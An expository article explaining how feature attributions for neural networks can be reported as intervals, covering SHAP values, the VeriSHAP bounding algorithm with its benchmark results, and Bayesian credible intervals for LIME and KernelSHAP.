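# Feature attributions reported as intervals and bounds for neural networks

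## What a feature attribution is and what an interval around it can mean

A feature attribution is a score that measures how much an input feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The features may be the pixels of an image or the entries of a loan application, and the output may be a price, a probability or the score of a class. In a linear regression, the coefficients show each feature's role. Neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to read a feature's role from their parameters, so researchers compute attributions after training. Most methods return one number per feature, but some return an attribution interval, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the score. The interval may reflect an unfinished computation, a small sample, or doubt about which model or population the score should describe.

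### The input gradient

The simplest attribution for a neural network is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each feature at the input being explained. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on an image classifier. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near a given image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a deep network's nonlinear class score by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot.

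The function f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1, is small enough to work through by hand. It is a neural network with a single ReLU, a unit that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 1), the expression x1 + x2 − 1 equals 1, so the unit is active and both derivatives are 1. At (0, 0), the expression equals −1, so the output stays at zero under any small change to the inputs and both derivatives are 0.

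The gradient is a local measure, and it can mislead anyone who wants to account for the whole output. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) the output rises from 0 to 1, but the derivatives at (1, 1) imply a rise of 2, because each feature rises by 1. Those derivatives do not reflect the flat region where x1 + x2 is below 1.

### The SHAP value

SHAP values divide the change in output exactly among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint gain among players. Here the players are features. A coalition is a subset S of features that keep their observed values while other values replace the rest, and the value function v(S) is the model's expected output for that coalition. For a model with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

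φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in output when i joins the coalition. The left-hand bracket is its weight. If one adds the features in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. They always sum to 1, so a SHAP value is an average of marginal contributions. The SHAP values of all features together sum to the prediction minus v(∅), the output when every feature has a replacement value.

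For the function f at (1, 1), take (0, 0) as the baseline, meaning that 0 replaces any feature outside the coalition.

| Coalition | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

With two features, both weights are 1/2. Adding x1 to the empty coalition does not change the output, and adding it to the coalition {x2} raises the output by 1, so the SHAP value of x1 is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. By symmetry x2 also gets 1/2, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 1.

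The table has four rows because two features form four coalitions. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so enumerating them all is already infeasible for a small image of 784 pixels.

### How replacement values change the score

The formula does not specify the replacement values. With (0, 0.5) as the baseline, the same function at the same input gives x1 a SHAP value of 3/4 and x2 a value of 1/4. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x1's value is 0 because its replacement equals its observed value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and zeros as the baseline. For the same man and an equivalent model, gender's score changes from 0 to −10 when its 0/1 coding is reversed.

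Practitioners usually average over many replacement values to avoid relying on one arbitrary baseline. The marginal value function draws these values from the whole population, whatever the coalition contains. The conditional value function draws them only from members of the population who share the coalition's observed values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, then assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable, which makes the conditional version the same as the marginal one. The two generally give different scores when features depend on one another.

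Conditional and marginal value functions can give very different attributions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider the function y² with two inputs, x and y, so the output does not depend on x. They explain the input (5, 5), which is very rare. The rest of the population splits evenly between (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output is close to 2.5, while the prediction is 25. Under the conditional value function, knowing that x is 5 identifies the input as surely as knowing that y is 5, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference of 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25. Under the marginal value function, y gets 22.5 and x gets zero.

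Sundararajan and Najmi consider the conditional result hazardous because an auditor who sees a large score for a protected attribute might wrongly conclude that the model uses it. One can also defend the result, because x carries information about the prediction in this population. The disagreement is about which quantity a user needs, so a better calculation will not resolve it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from many such cases that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should report those assumptions along with its scores.

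### The target quantity and the sources of width

The same caution applies even more strongly to intervals. An interval can't be interpreted until its author names the target quantity, which is the exact quantity it bounds. In the y² example, the interval from 0 to 0 is exactly right for the marginal SHAP value of x but misses the conditional SHAP value by 11.25.

Depending on the target quantity, width can come from eight sources:

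- A computation may stop before it has dealt with every coalition separately, as in the provable bounds on one network's SHAP values by Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*.
- Some methods estimate scores from the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, and a limited number of copies leaves sampling error.
- Attributions can change from one input to the next, so an interval may have to span a whole neighbourhood of inputs.
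- The population that supplies the replacement values may be uncertain, which leads Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, to compute SHAP ranges over a set of candidate distributions.
- Finite data leave the best possible model unknown, and Marx et al. (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, build sets that contain that model's explanation with high probability.
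- Many models may predict about equally well while relying on different features, a possibility that *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* raises against methods that hold one model fixed.
- A finite test set gives only an estimate of how much a feature matters in the population.
- A relevant variable may be missing from the data altogether, and then even unlimited data may narrow the target quantity only to a range.

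Intervals can also have other meanings. For example, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a decision tree fixed and computes how far its SHAP values could move if a few unlabelled examples were added to the training data. The results cover trees and random forests but do not apply directly to neural networks, because they depend on the SHAP value being a linear function of the values at a tree's leaves.

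The function f shows how differently these intervals behave. Suppose someone has evaluated it at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) and knows only that its outputs lie between 0 and 1. The output at (0, 1) could be anything in that range, so the SHAP value of x1 lies between 0 and 1/2 and that of x2 between 1/2 and 1. Evaluating f there shrinks both intervals to the single point 1/2. If instead f is fully known but the baseline could be any point of the unit square, the SHAP value of x1 ranges from 0 to 1, and further computation cannot narrow that interval.

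The width of the gradient's interval depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If both inputs stay between 0.6 and 1, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 throughout and the interval has no width. If they can fall to 0.4, the neighbourhood includes part of the flat region, where the derivative is 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 1.

### Three kinds of interval

Two intervals with the same endpoints can also come with different guarantees. A sound bound provably contains the target quantity under the stated assumptions. The interval from 0 to 1/2 for x1 is sound if the outputs lie between 0 and 1. It is also tight, meaning the target quantity can reach both endpoints under those assumptions.

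Sound bounds are often looser than that. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, set out the rules of interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range guaranteed to contain it. When one range is subtracted from another, the lower end of the result is the first range's lowest value minus the second's highest, and the upper end is the first's highest minus the second's lowest. If x is between 0 and 1, this rule gives a range from −1 to 1 for x − x, although the answer is always 0. The range is too wide because the rule treats the two occurrences of x as if they could vary separately.

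A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the target quantity in 95% of repeated samples. This rate, called coverage, is a property of the procedure, and it implies less about any one interval than most readers assume. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the procedure returns the entire number line, and otherwise it returns an empty interval. Its coverage is exactly 50%, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it contains the mean.

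A narrow confidence interval does not always indicate a precise estimate, either. In another example from Morey and colleagues, two researchers each analyse a random half of the same 50 participants. One obtains 52 ± 2 and the other 53 ± 4. Each half has 25 people, so the mean of the full data set must be 52.5, and the estimate with the narrower interval deserves no extra weight.

A Bayesian credible interval does permit a direct probability statement. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes its interval as having a 95% chance of containing the feature importance, which is how most users would like to read any interval. This reading requires a prior distribution and a statistical model of the data. The paper's model is a linear approximation of the network near the input, with normally distributed errors, and the 95% holds only given that model.

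The difference matters in practice because there are usually many attributions. Sound bounds hold for all of a network's features at once. If 100 features each have a 95% confidence interval, about five of the intervals will miss the true value on average, and the reader can't tell which.

### Four plain tests

An interval can carry a valid guarantee and still be useless. The 2025 paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* gives a formal account of when an explanation narrows down what a model could be doing, but four plain questions settle most cases:

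1. Is the interval narrower than the range known beforehand?
2. Does it settle the sign of the attribution?
3. Does it settle the order of two features?
4. Does it separate the feature from zero?

The known range is often easy to work out. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, Cifuentes and colleagues note that every SHAP value lies between −1 and 1, so an interval with those endpoints adds no information. They also formalize the other three questions by asking whether a feature's SHAP value can be positive under one distribution and negative under another, whether it can be zero, and whether one feature's SHAP value is at least as high as another's under every distribution.

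After the three evaluations of f described above, the interval for x1 was 0 to 1/2 and the interval for x2 was 1/2 to 1. Both are narrower than the initial range of −1 to 1. Neither score can be negative, and x2's score must be positive, but x1's may be zero. x2 scores at least as high as x1, with a tie only if both equal 1/2.

Overlapping intervals do not always leave the order of the features uncertain. For example, the function 2·x1 + x2 can be explained at (1, 1) against a baseline (b, b), where b is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The SHAP values are 2(1 − b) for x1 and 1 − b for x2, so their intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1]. These overlap, but x1's value is never below x2's because both depend on the same b. A method that reports each feature's interval separately omits this dependence.

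### Ranges of feature values

Intervals around attributions are easy to confuse with explanations that give a range of values for the feature itself. Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, give the example of a medical prediction that stays the same for any patient between 175 and 185 cm tall and between 50 and 60 years old. These bounds are in centimetres and years, and they describe where the prediction holds, not how much height or age contributed to it.

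Unlike an attribution interval, which improves as it narrows, a range of feature values improves as it widens, because the rule then applies to more cases. Rocha Filho and colleagues tested two ways of widening such ranges on support vector machines and small neural networks. They count the better method's increase in coverage, up to 72.60% more instances, as a success, though it took 55.65% more computing time.

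Allowing a wider range for one feature can also narrow the range allowed for another. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever f is above zero, that is, whenever x1 + x2 > 1. At (1, 1), the output stays "yes" as long as both features stay between 0.6 and 1. But if x1 may fall to 0.2, x2 has to stay above 0.8. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, object that separate ranges can never express such a relation. They compute explanations for neural networks that can include conditions on several features at once, such as x1 + x2 > 1.

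## Provable bounds on the exact SHAP values of a neural network

Once the network, the input and the replacement values are fixed, every SHAP value is a definite number, and the only obstacle to computing it is the number of coalitions. Boetius and colleagues presented the algorithm VeriSHAP at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It gives lower and upper bounds on each SHAP value while the calculation is still running. The bounds are sound from the first step and meet at the exact value if the calculation runs to the end.

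### Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute

The formula for a SHAP value sums 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions for a model with n features, but some models allow a shortcut. In linear regression, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its observed value and its average replacement value. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, computing the SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. Both are therefore easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and random forests, but not for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions.

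Computing all of a neural network's exact SHAP values can be at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. Suppose the inputs of f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) can only be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The function outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere, like a logical "and". Its SHAP values at (1, 1) sum to 3/4, so the average output is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, which means one of the four inputs satisfies the formula. A larger network can encode a formula with hundreds of variables, and the same calculation would give the number of solutions.

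*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard even for binarized networks with a single hidden layer, by reduction from counting the solutions of logical formulas. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

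VeriSHAP takes its replacement values from a single baseline or from a background set of 100 examples. Computing the average output then takes at most 100 evaluations, so the subtraction no longer gives a quantity that is hard to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) gave a different argument for this case, based on weighted voting, in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Each voter has a number of votes, and a motion passes if its supporters' votes reach a quota. A "dummy" is a voter who never changes the result, whoever else votes in favour. Deciding whether a voter is a dummy is co-NP-complete, so a fast method is very unlikely to exist. A sigmoid network can imitate the vote, and a voter's SHAP value then exceeds a known threshold exactly when that voter is not a dummy. Exact SHAP values are therefore hard to compute even with one baseline, and a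 larger background set can't make the general problem easier.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks may be much easier. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes an architecture built to compute its own Shapley values in a single forward pass, whereas an ordinary network needs a pass for each of 2ⁿ masked inputs. VeriSHAP works on ordinary networks and is designed to handle many coalitions in one calculation.

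### Bounding the output for many coalitions at once

The calculation comes from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The field's main tool is bound propagation, which starts from a range of inputs and bounds the output of each layer in turn.

The simplest version uses interval arithmetic. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. The lower limit uses the opposite ends. A ReLU then acts on each limit. For example, if both inputs of f lie between 0.4 and 1, then x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.2 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1.

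Interval arithmetic gives an overly wide range for x − x, which is a serious problem for SHAP values because a marginal contribution is the difference between two outputs of the same network. For example, for the function x1 + x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the marginal contribution of x1 is (1 + m) − m, where m is 1 if x2 is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. This is always 1, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and returns [0, 2].

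Linear bound propagation avoids this loss. It bounds the output below and above with linear functions of the input instead of numbers, so the two occurrences of m cancel and the result is exactly 1. The method loses precision only at nonlinear units. For example, if a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the method replaces its bent graph with straight lines above and below. In its main experiments, VeriSHAP uses CROWN-IBP, which combines interval arithmetic with linear bounds.

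Bound propagation works on ranges of numbers, but coalitions are sets of features, so VeriSHAP gives each feature a switch that is 1 if the feature keeps its observed value and 0 if it takes its replacement value. Features whose status is still undecided get the whole range from 0 to 1. This range includes inputs that belong to no coalition, such as a pixel halfway between its observed and replacement values. The bounds remain sound because the range still covers all the real coalitions. Boetius and colleagues found that the extra inputs added little width on three small tabular datasets, where nearly all the looseness came from bound propagation. With a background set, the algorithm bounds the output for each background example and averages the bounds.

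### Splitting the coalitions into branches

VeriSHAP groups coalitions into branches. A branch consists of all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others, with the remaining features undecided. To bound the SHAP value of feature i, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one branch that holds every coalition without i.
2. In each branch, use bound propagation to find a lower and an upper limit on the marginal contribution of i.
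3. Multiply both limits by the branch weight, which is the sum of the Shapley weights of all coalitions in the branch.
4. Add up the lower products to get the lower bound on the SHAP value, and the upper products to get the upper bound.
5. If the interval is still too wide, pick a branch and an undecided feature, split the branch into coalitions with and without that feature, and return to step 2.

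The method would be useless if finding a branch weight meant visiting every coalition. Fortunately there is a closed formula. If a branch has s decided features, of which r are included, its weight is

1 / [(s + 1) · C(s, r)],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. The proof in the paper uses an integral, but the formula also follows from the random orders behind the SHAP value. A branch's weight is the probability that, in a random order of the features, its included features come before i and its excluded features come after. Only i and the s decided features matter for this. The chance that exactly r of the s come before i is 1/(s + 1), and the chance that they are the right r is 1/C(s, r).

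The formula for a branch's weight does not include the total number of features. With 64 features, a branch that includes two and excludes one contains 2⁶⁰ coalitions, and its weight is 1/(4 × 3) = 1/12.

The function f at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) illustrates the whole procedure. Let m again be the switch for x2. The output is max(0, m) with x1 and max(0, m − 1) without it. For m between 0 and 1, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second is always 0, so the marginal contribution of x1 lies between 0 and 1. The first branch has no decided features, so its weight is 1 and the first interval for x1 is [0, 1].

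One split on x2 finishes the calculation. The marginal contribution is exactly 1 in the branch that includes x2 and exactly 0 in the branch that excludes it. Both branches have weight 1/2, so both bounds equal 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

### What the theorems guarantee

Boetius and colleagues prove three main results about this procedure. The first is soundness, which means that the SHAP value lies between the two sums for any division of the coalitions into branches, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid interval.

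The procedure also terminates. In the worst case, it splits until every branch holds a single coalition. Bound propagation then returns exact contributions, and the interval shrinks to a point. The procedure can therefore reach any chosen precision, though the time needed may grow exponentially with the number of features.

For a linear model, linear bound propagation gives the exact SHAP value before any split. A feature's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, as in the example of x1 + x2, and linear bounds recover that constant. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so a branch where the network stays on one piece may also need no further splits. The paper's condition for this, that the contribution is linear within each branch, is slightly too weak, because the contribution has to be constant. In the first branch for f, the marginal contribution of x1 is exactly m, which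 is linear, yet the interval still runs from 0 to 1.

### Bounding all features together

Repeating the procedure for each feature would duplicate much of the work, so the implemented algorithm bounds all SHAP values at once. It splits the full set of coalitions into branches and bounds the value function v in each one, rather than any one feature's marginal contribution. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of v over coalitions with the feature minus a weighted sum over coalitions without it, so the same bounds on v can be used for every feature.

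The drawback is that the intervals start out wider. The output of f lies between 0 and 1 over all four coalitions, so the algorithm has to allow for an output of 0 with x1 and 1 without it, or the reverse. Both features therefore start at [−1, 1]. A split on x1 narrows its interval to [0, 1] and that of x2 to [−1/2, 1/2]. A second split, on x2 among the coalitions that include x1, gives exactly 1/2 for both features. The algorithm never has to separate the empty coalition from {x2}, because bound propagation has already shown that the output is 0 for both. VeriSHAP removes such finished branches from memory and keeps only their total.

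The guarantee for linear models doesn't hold for this joint version. For the model x1 + x2, the output ranges from 0 to 2, so the first interval for x1 runs from −2 to 2. The joint version reaches exact values only when v is constant within every branch, which requires listing all the coalitions in a linear model where every feature matters.

How quickly the algorithm narrows the bounds depends heavily on which branches it splits and on which features. By default, it picks the branches with the largest product of weight and width, since they add most to the width of the final interval. It splits each one on the feature to which the output could be most sensitive, judged by bounds on the gradient. For a network trained on Sonar, a dataset with 60 features, the algorithm reached fairly narrow bounds in 13 seconds when it chose features this way, but failed to reach them in 400 seconds when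 it split features in a fixed order.

### An image with 64 superpixels

In an experiment on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Boetius and colleagues divided an image of a "2" into an 8×8 grid and treated each of the 64 cells, called superpixels, as one feature. They then explained the score that a small convolutional network gave to the class "4", using zeros as the baseline.

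VeriSHAP computed bounds on the SHAP values of an image's 64 superpixels, which form 2⁶⁴ coalitions, more than 10¹⁹. The first bounds were too wide to be useful. After 25 seconds and 120 rounds of splitting, they were narrow enough to show which parts of the image raised or lowered the score. After 34 seconds and 512 rounds, VeriSHAP had computed the exact value for every superpixel.

Much of the speed comes from the choice of image and baseline. Each round splits at most 4,096 branches, so the run needed no more than about 2.1 million splits, roughly the number needed to list every coalition of 21 features. The paper attributes the early finish to outputs that stay constant across many coalitions, likely because MNIST images have a black background. If black pixels have the value zero, replacing them with a zero baseline changes nothing, so only the superpixels that contain ink can affect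 the output. This case is therefore much easier than 2⁶⁴ coalitions would suggest.

### Results on tabular data

Tabular datasets better show what the method can usually handle. Boetius and colleagues trained fully connected networks on a range of public datasets, one per dataset, and explained each network's output for the first ten test examples. They took the replacement values from 100 background examples. They compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimized program that lists every coalition, and set a limit of 600 seconds.

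In the table, "within 10%" means the half-range (half the distance between the two bounds) is at most 10% of the network's output. The times are medians, and a dash means the program ran out of time or memory.

| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP within 10% | VeriSHAP within 1% | VeriSHAP exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
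| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| BreastCancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Listing every coalition is faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features. With more features, ExactSHAP ran out of GPU memory, while VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features, or 2²⁵ coalitions.

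Even these exact runs may have come close to listing every coalition. In a separate test on one example per dataset, plain interval arithmetic reached exact values sooner than CROWN-IBP, taking 257 seconds rather than 315 on Auto. Both methods give the exact output for a single coalition, so the one that needs less computation finishes first if most branches have to be split down to single coalitions. Tighter bounds help when the calculation stops early. After 400 seconds on Sonar, the half-range was 1.13% of the output with CROWN-IBP and 28.77% with interval arithmetic.

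The Sonar bounds in the table cover 2⁶⁰ coalitions and took 13 seconds to compute. They extend 10% of the output in each direction, while an equal share of the output would be less than 2% for each of the 60 features. An interval that wide can identify a dominant feature but does not settle the sign of a typical one. The half-range of 1.13% after 400 seconds is much more useful, though it comes from a single example.

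VeriSHAP failed to produce narrow bounds on three other datasets, HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56) and Online News (58), although all three have fewer features than Sonar. The LungCancer network is also smaller than the Sonar network, with two hidden layers of four units each, compared with two of 32. Neither the number of features nor the size of the network therefore reliably predicts how hard it is to obtain narrow bounds.

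The first interval better predicts how much computation a run will need. Across the tabular networks, its half-range relative to the output correlated strongly with the number of branches needed to get within 10% (r = 0.956 on logarithmic scales). A user can therefore tell within the first step whether a long run is likely to be worthwhile.

### How accurate are the usual estimates?

Most people who compute SHAP values for neural networks use estimators, which evaluate a sample of coalitions and return one number per feature. Researchers could previously check these estimates against exact values only on small problems or on models such as decision trees, for which exact values take little computation. VeriSHAP provides exact values for somewhat larger neural networks.

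KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, uses regression to fit one score per feature so that the scores in each coalition add up as closely as possible to the change in output that the coalition causes. With suitable weights, and with the scores constrained to add up to the full change in output, the best fit over all coalitions gives the exact SHAP values. KernelSHAP fits the scores to only a sample of coalitions.

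KernelSHAP's accuracy depends on which coalitions it samples, and it favours very small and very large ones by a rule of thumb. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces this with a rule from the theory of regression. Its method, LeverageSHAP, chooses a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. In the paper's experiments, this roughly halved the error of the standard KernelSHAP program. LeverageSHAP also guarantees that, with high probability, the fit is close to the best possible, using a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee applies to the fit as a whole and does not give an interval for a particular feature.

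*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) presents TreeMSR, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the value function on the sampled coalitions. It computes the trees' SHAP values exactly, then uses the same sample to estimate a correction for the difference between the trees and the real value function. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the trees imitate the value function. In the paper's experiments, TreeMSR's average error was up to 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, but with few samples it did worse than KernelSHAP.

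Boetius and colleagues ran each estimator 100 times on several tabular networks, with the average input as the baseline, and measured its mean squared error against the exact values from VeriSHAP. LeverageSHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, a weakness that earlier tests on tree-based models had not made obvious.

They also compared the estimators with VeriSHAP on Mushroom, Default and Auto, this time with 100 background examples. They increased the sample size until each estimator ran out of memory, and recorded the largest error for any feature. Neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. The table gives the time for 100 runs of each estimator at its largest sample size, and the time VeriSHAP needed to compute exact values.

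| Method | Mushroom | Default | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 100 runs | 346 s | 123 s | 351 s |
| LeverageSHAP, 100 runs | 291 s | 324 s | 314 s |
| TreeMSR, 100 runs | 895 s | 132 s | 341 s |
| VeriSHAP, exact | 25 s | 133 s | 316 s |

The comparison favors VeriSHAP because few users would run an estimator 100 times. The runs are repeated because a single run does not show how much the result might vary, but ten would already give a rough idea of the spread. One run of KernelSHAP on Auto takes about 3.5 seconds. Sampling methods can also report their own uncertainty, as Slack and colleagues do with credible intervals. VeriSHAP is the better choice when the problem is small enough and someone needs a guarantee or a reference value.

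### Limits of the method

For images, pixels must be grouped into superpixels, which changes the quantity being bounded because a group's SHAP value need not equal the sum of its members' values. Consider max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The output is 1 only when all three features are present, so each gets a SHAP value of 1/3. If x1 and x2 are grouped, the group and x3 each get 1/2, although x1 and x2 had a total of 2/3 when treated separately. Bounds on the exact SHAP values for an 8×8 grid therefore hold only for that grid, not for single pixels or a different grid.

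Boetius and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 32,768 units on Mushroom, an easy task, and the time to reach exact SHAP values grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of these networks classified the data perfectly, so they had probably learned similar functions. The type of unit made a large difference. A Mushroom network with eight ReLUs took 25 seconds, while one with eight tanh units, which are curved everywhere, took 670 seconds.

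The networks in these experiments are much smaller than modern image classifiers or language models. The MNIST network has about 1,600 ReLUs. For two sets of colour images, the experimenters had to reduce the number of branches processed at once and extend the time limit to two hours. Other kinds of verified explanation already work on larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports results for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units, but its explanations concern the robustness of a prediction and do not require a weighted sum over all coalitions. Faster verification would also help VeriSHAP, but it would not remove the exponential worst case.

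The bounds apply only to the chosen value function. Boetius and colleagues explained the same MNIST image with two baselines, all zeros and the average training image, so the two runs bounded different SHAP values. In the tabular experiments, the bounds hold for the 100 background examples used. Another 100 examples from the same population would give different SHAP values, and even a narrow VeriSHAP interval does not account for this variation.

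## Credible intervals from sampled perturbations

VeriSHAP has to account for every coalition, which makes it too slow for large networks. LIME and KernelSHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, need only the network's outputs on a few hundred or a few thousand altered copies of the input, called perturbations. Both fit a linear model to these outputs and report its coefficients as attributions. Slack and colleagues added credible intervals to both methods, creating BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Using more perturbations narrows the intervals around the linear model's coefficients, but that model may still describe the network badly.

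### Two weighted regressions

To explain an image, LIME divides it into superpixels and gives each one a switch. It sets the switches at random, blacks out every superpixel whose switch is 0, and records the network's output f(z) for each setting z. It then finds the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − φᵀz]²,

where the sum runs over the perturbations, φᵀz is the sum of the coefficients whose switches are 1, and π(z) is the perturbation's weight. In LIME the weight falls with distance from the original input, and a setting called the kernel width determines how fast.

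KernelSHAP minimises the same sum with different weights. With n features, a coalition of k features has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)].

For four features, the formula gives a weight of 1/4 to each coalition of one or three features and 1/8 to each pair. It gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so, as Sarpong and Commey explain, KernelSHAP forces the linear model to match the output exactly at those two.

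KernelSHAP estimates the exact SHAP values, however nonlinear the network is. LIME's target is less definite because it is the best linear fit in a neighbourhood whose size the user chooses.

### The posterior and its two uncertainties

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP treat the network's output on a perturbation as

y = φᵀz + ε, where ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z).

The error term ε is the mismatch between the linear model and the network, and it may be larger for perturbations with a low weight. The coefficients have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance σ². The prior for σ² is so weak that the data almost entirely determine σ².

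These choices lead to a posterior in closed form. Let Z be the matrix with one perturbation per row, Π the diagonal matrix of weights, and I the identity matrix. The posterior mean of the coefficients is

φ̂ = V ZᵀΠy, with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹.

This is the ordinary weighted regression estimate, except that the prior adds the term I, which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. The posterior variance of a coefficient is its diagonal entry in V times the error variance. The width of an interval therefore depends on which perturbations the method used and on how far the outputs lie from the fitted line.

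The framework reports two uncertainties. Importance uncertainty is the credible interval around each coefficient. Error uncertainty describes the likely size of ε. Slack and colleagues summarise it by the probability density of ε at zero, which is higher when the linear model fits better.

Credible intervals can stop a user from reading too much into a small sample of perturbations. Slack and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. With 100 perturbations, the intervals overlapped and no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000, "Female" clearly ranked first.

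### How many perturbations are enough?

After a first batch of S perturbations, a user can estimate how many more will bring the intervals to a chosen size. The formula is

G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/q)²] − S,

where s² is the weighted mean squared error of the first fit, π̄ is the average weight, and q is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level, or 1.96 for 95%. The factor of 4 appears because each switch is 1 with probability 1/2 and so has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of a regression coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its feature.

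Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but their derivation sets W equal to q standard deviations, which is the half-width. Suppose the first 200 perturbations give s² = 0.04 and π̄ = 0.5. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 then takes about 492 perturbations in total, or 292 more. Halving that to 0.025 takes four times the total, about 1,967.

On MNIST images of the digit 4, the intervals were close to the requested size. The number of extra perturbations ranged from 200 to 5,000 across images for the loosest target, and up to 20,000 for stricter ones. A fixed default will therefore be wasteful for some inputs and far too small for others.

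### A narrow interval around a poor line

Two errors separate a fitted coefficient from the network's behaviour. Sampling error is the gap between the coefficient and the value that unlimited perturbations would give. Approximation error is the gap between the best linear model and the network. More perturbations remove only the sampling error. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of perturbations grows, the width of the importance interval shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the bias of the linear model.

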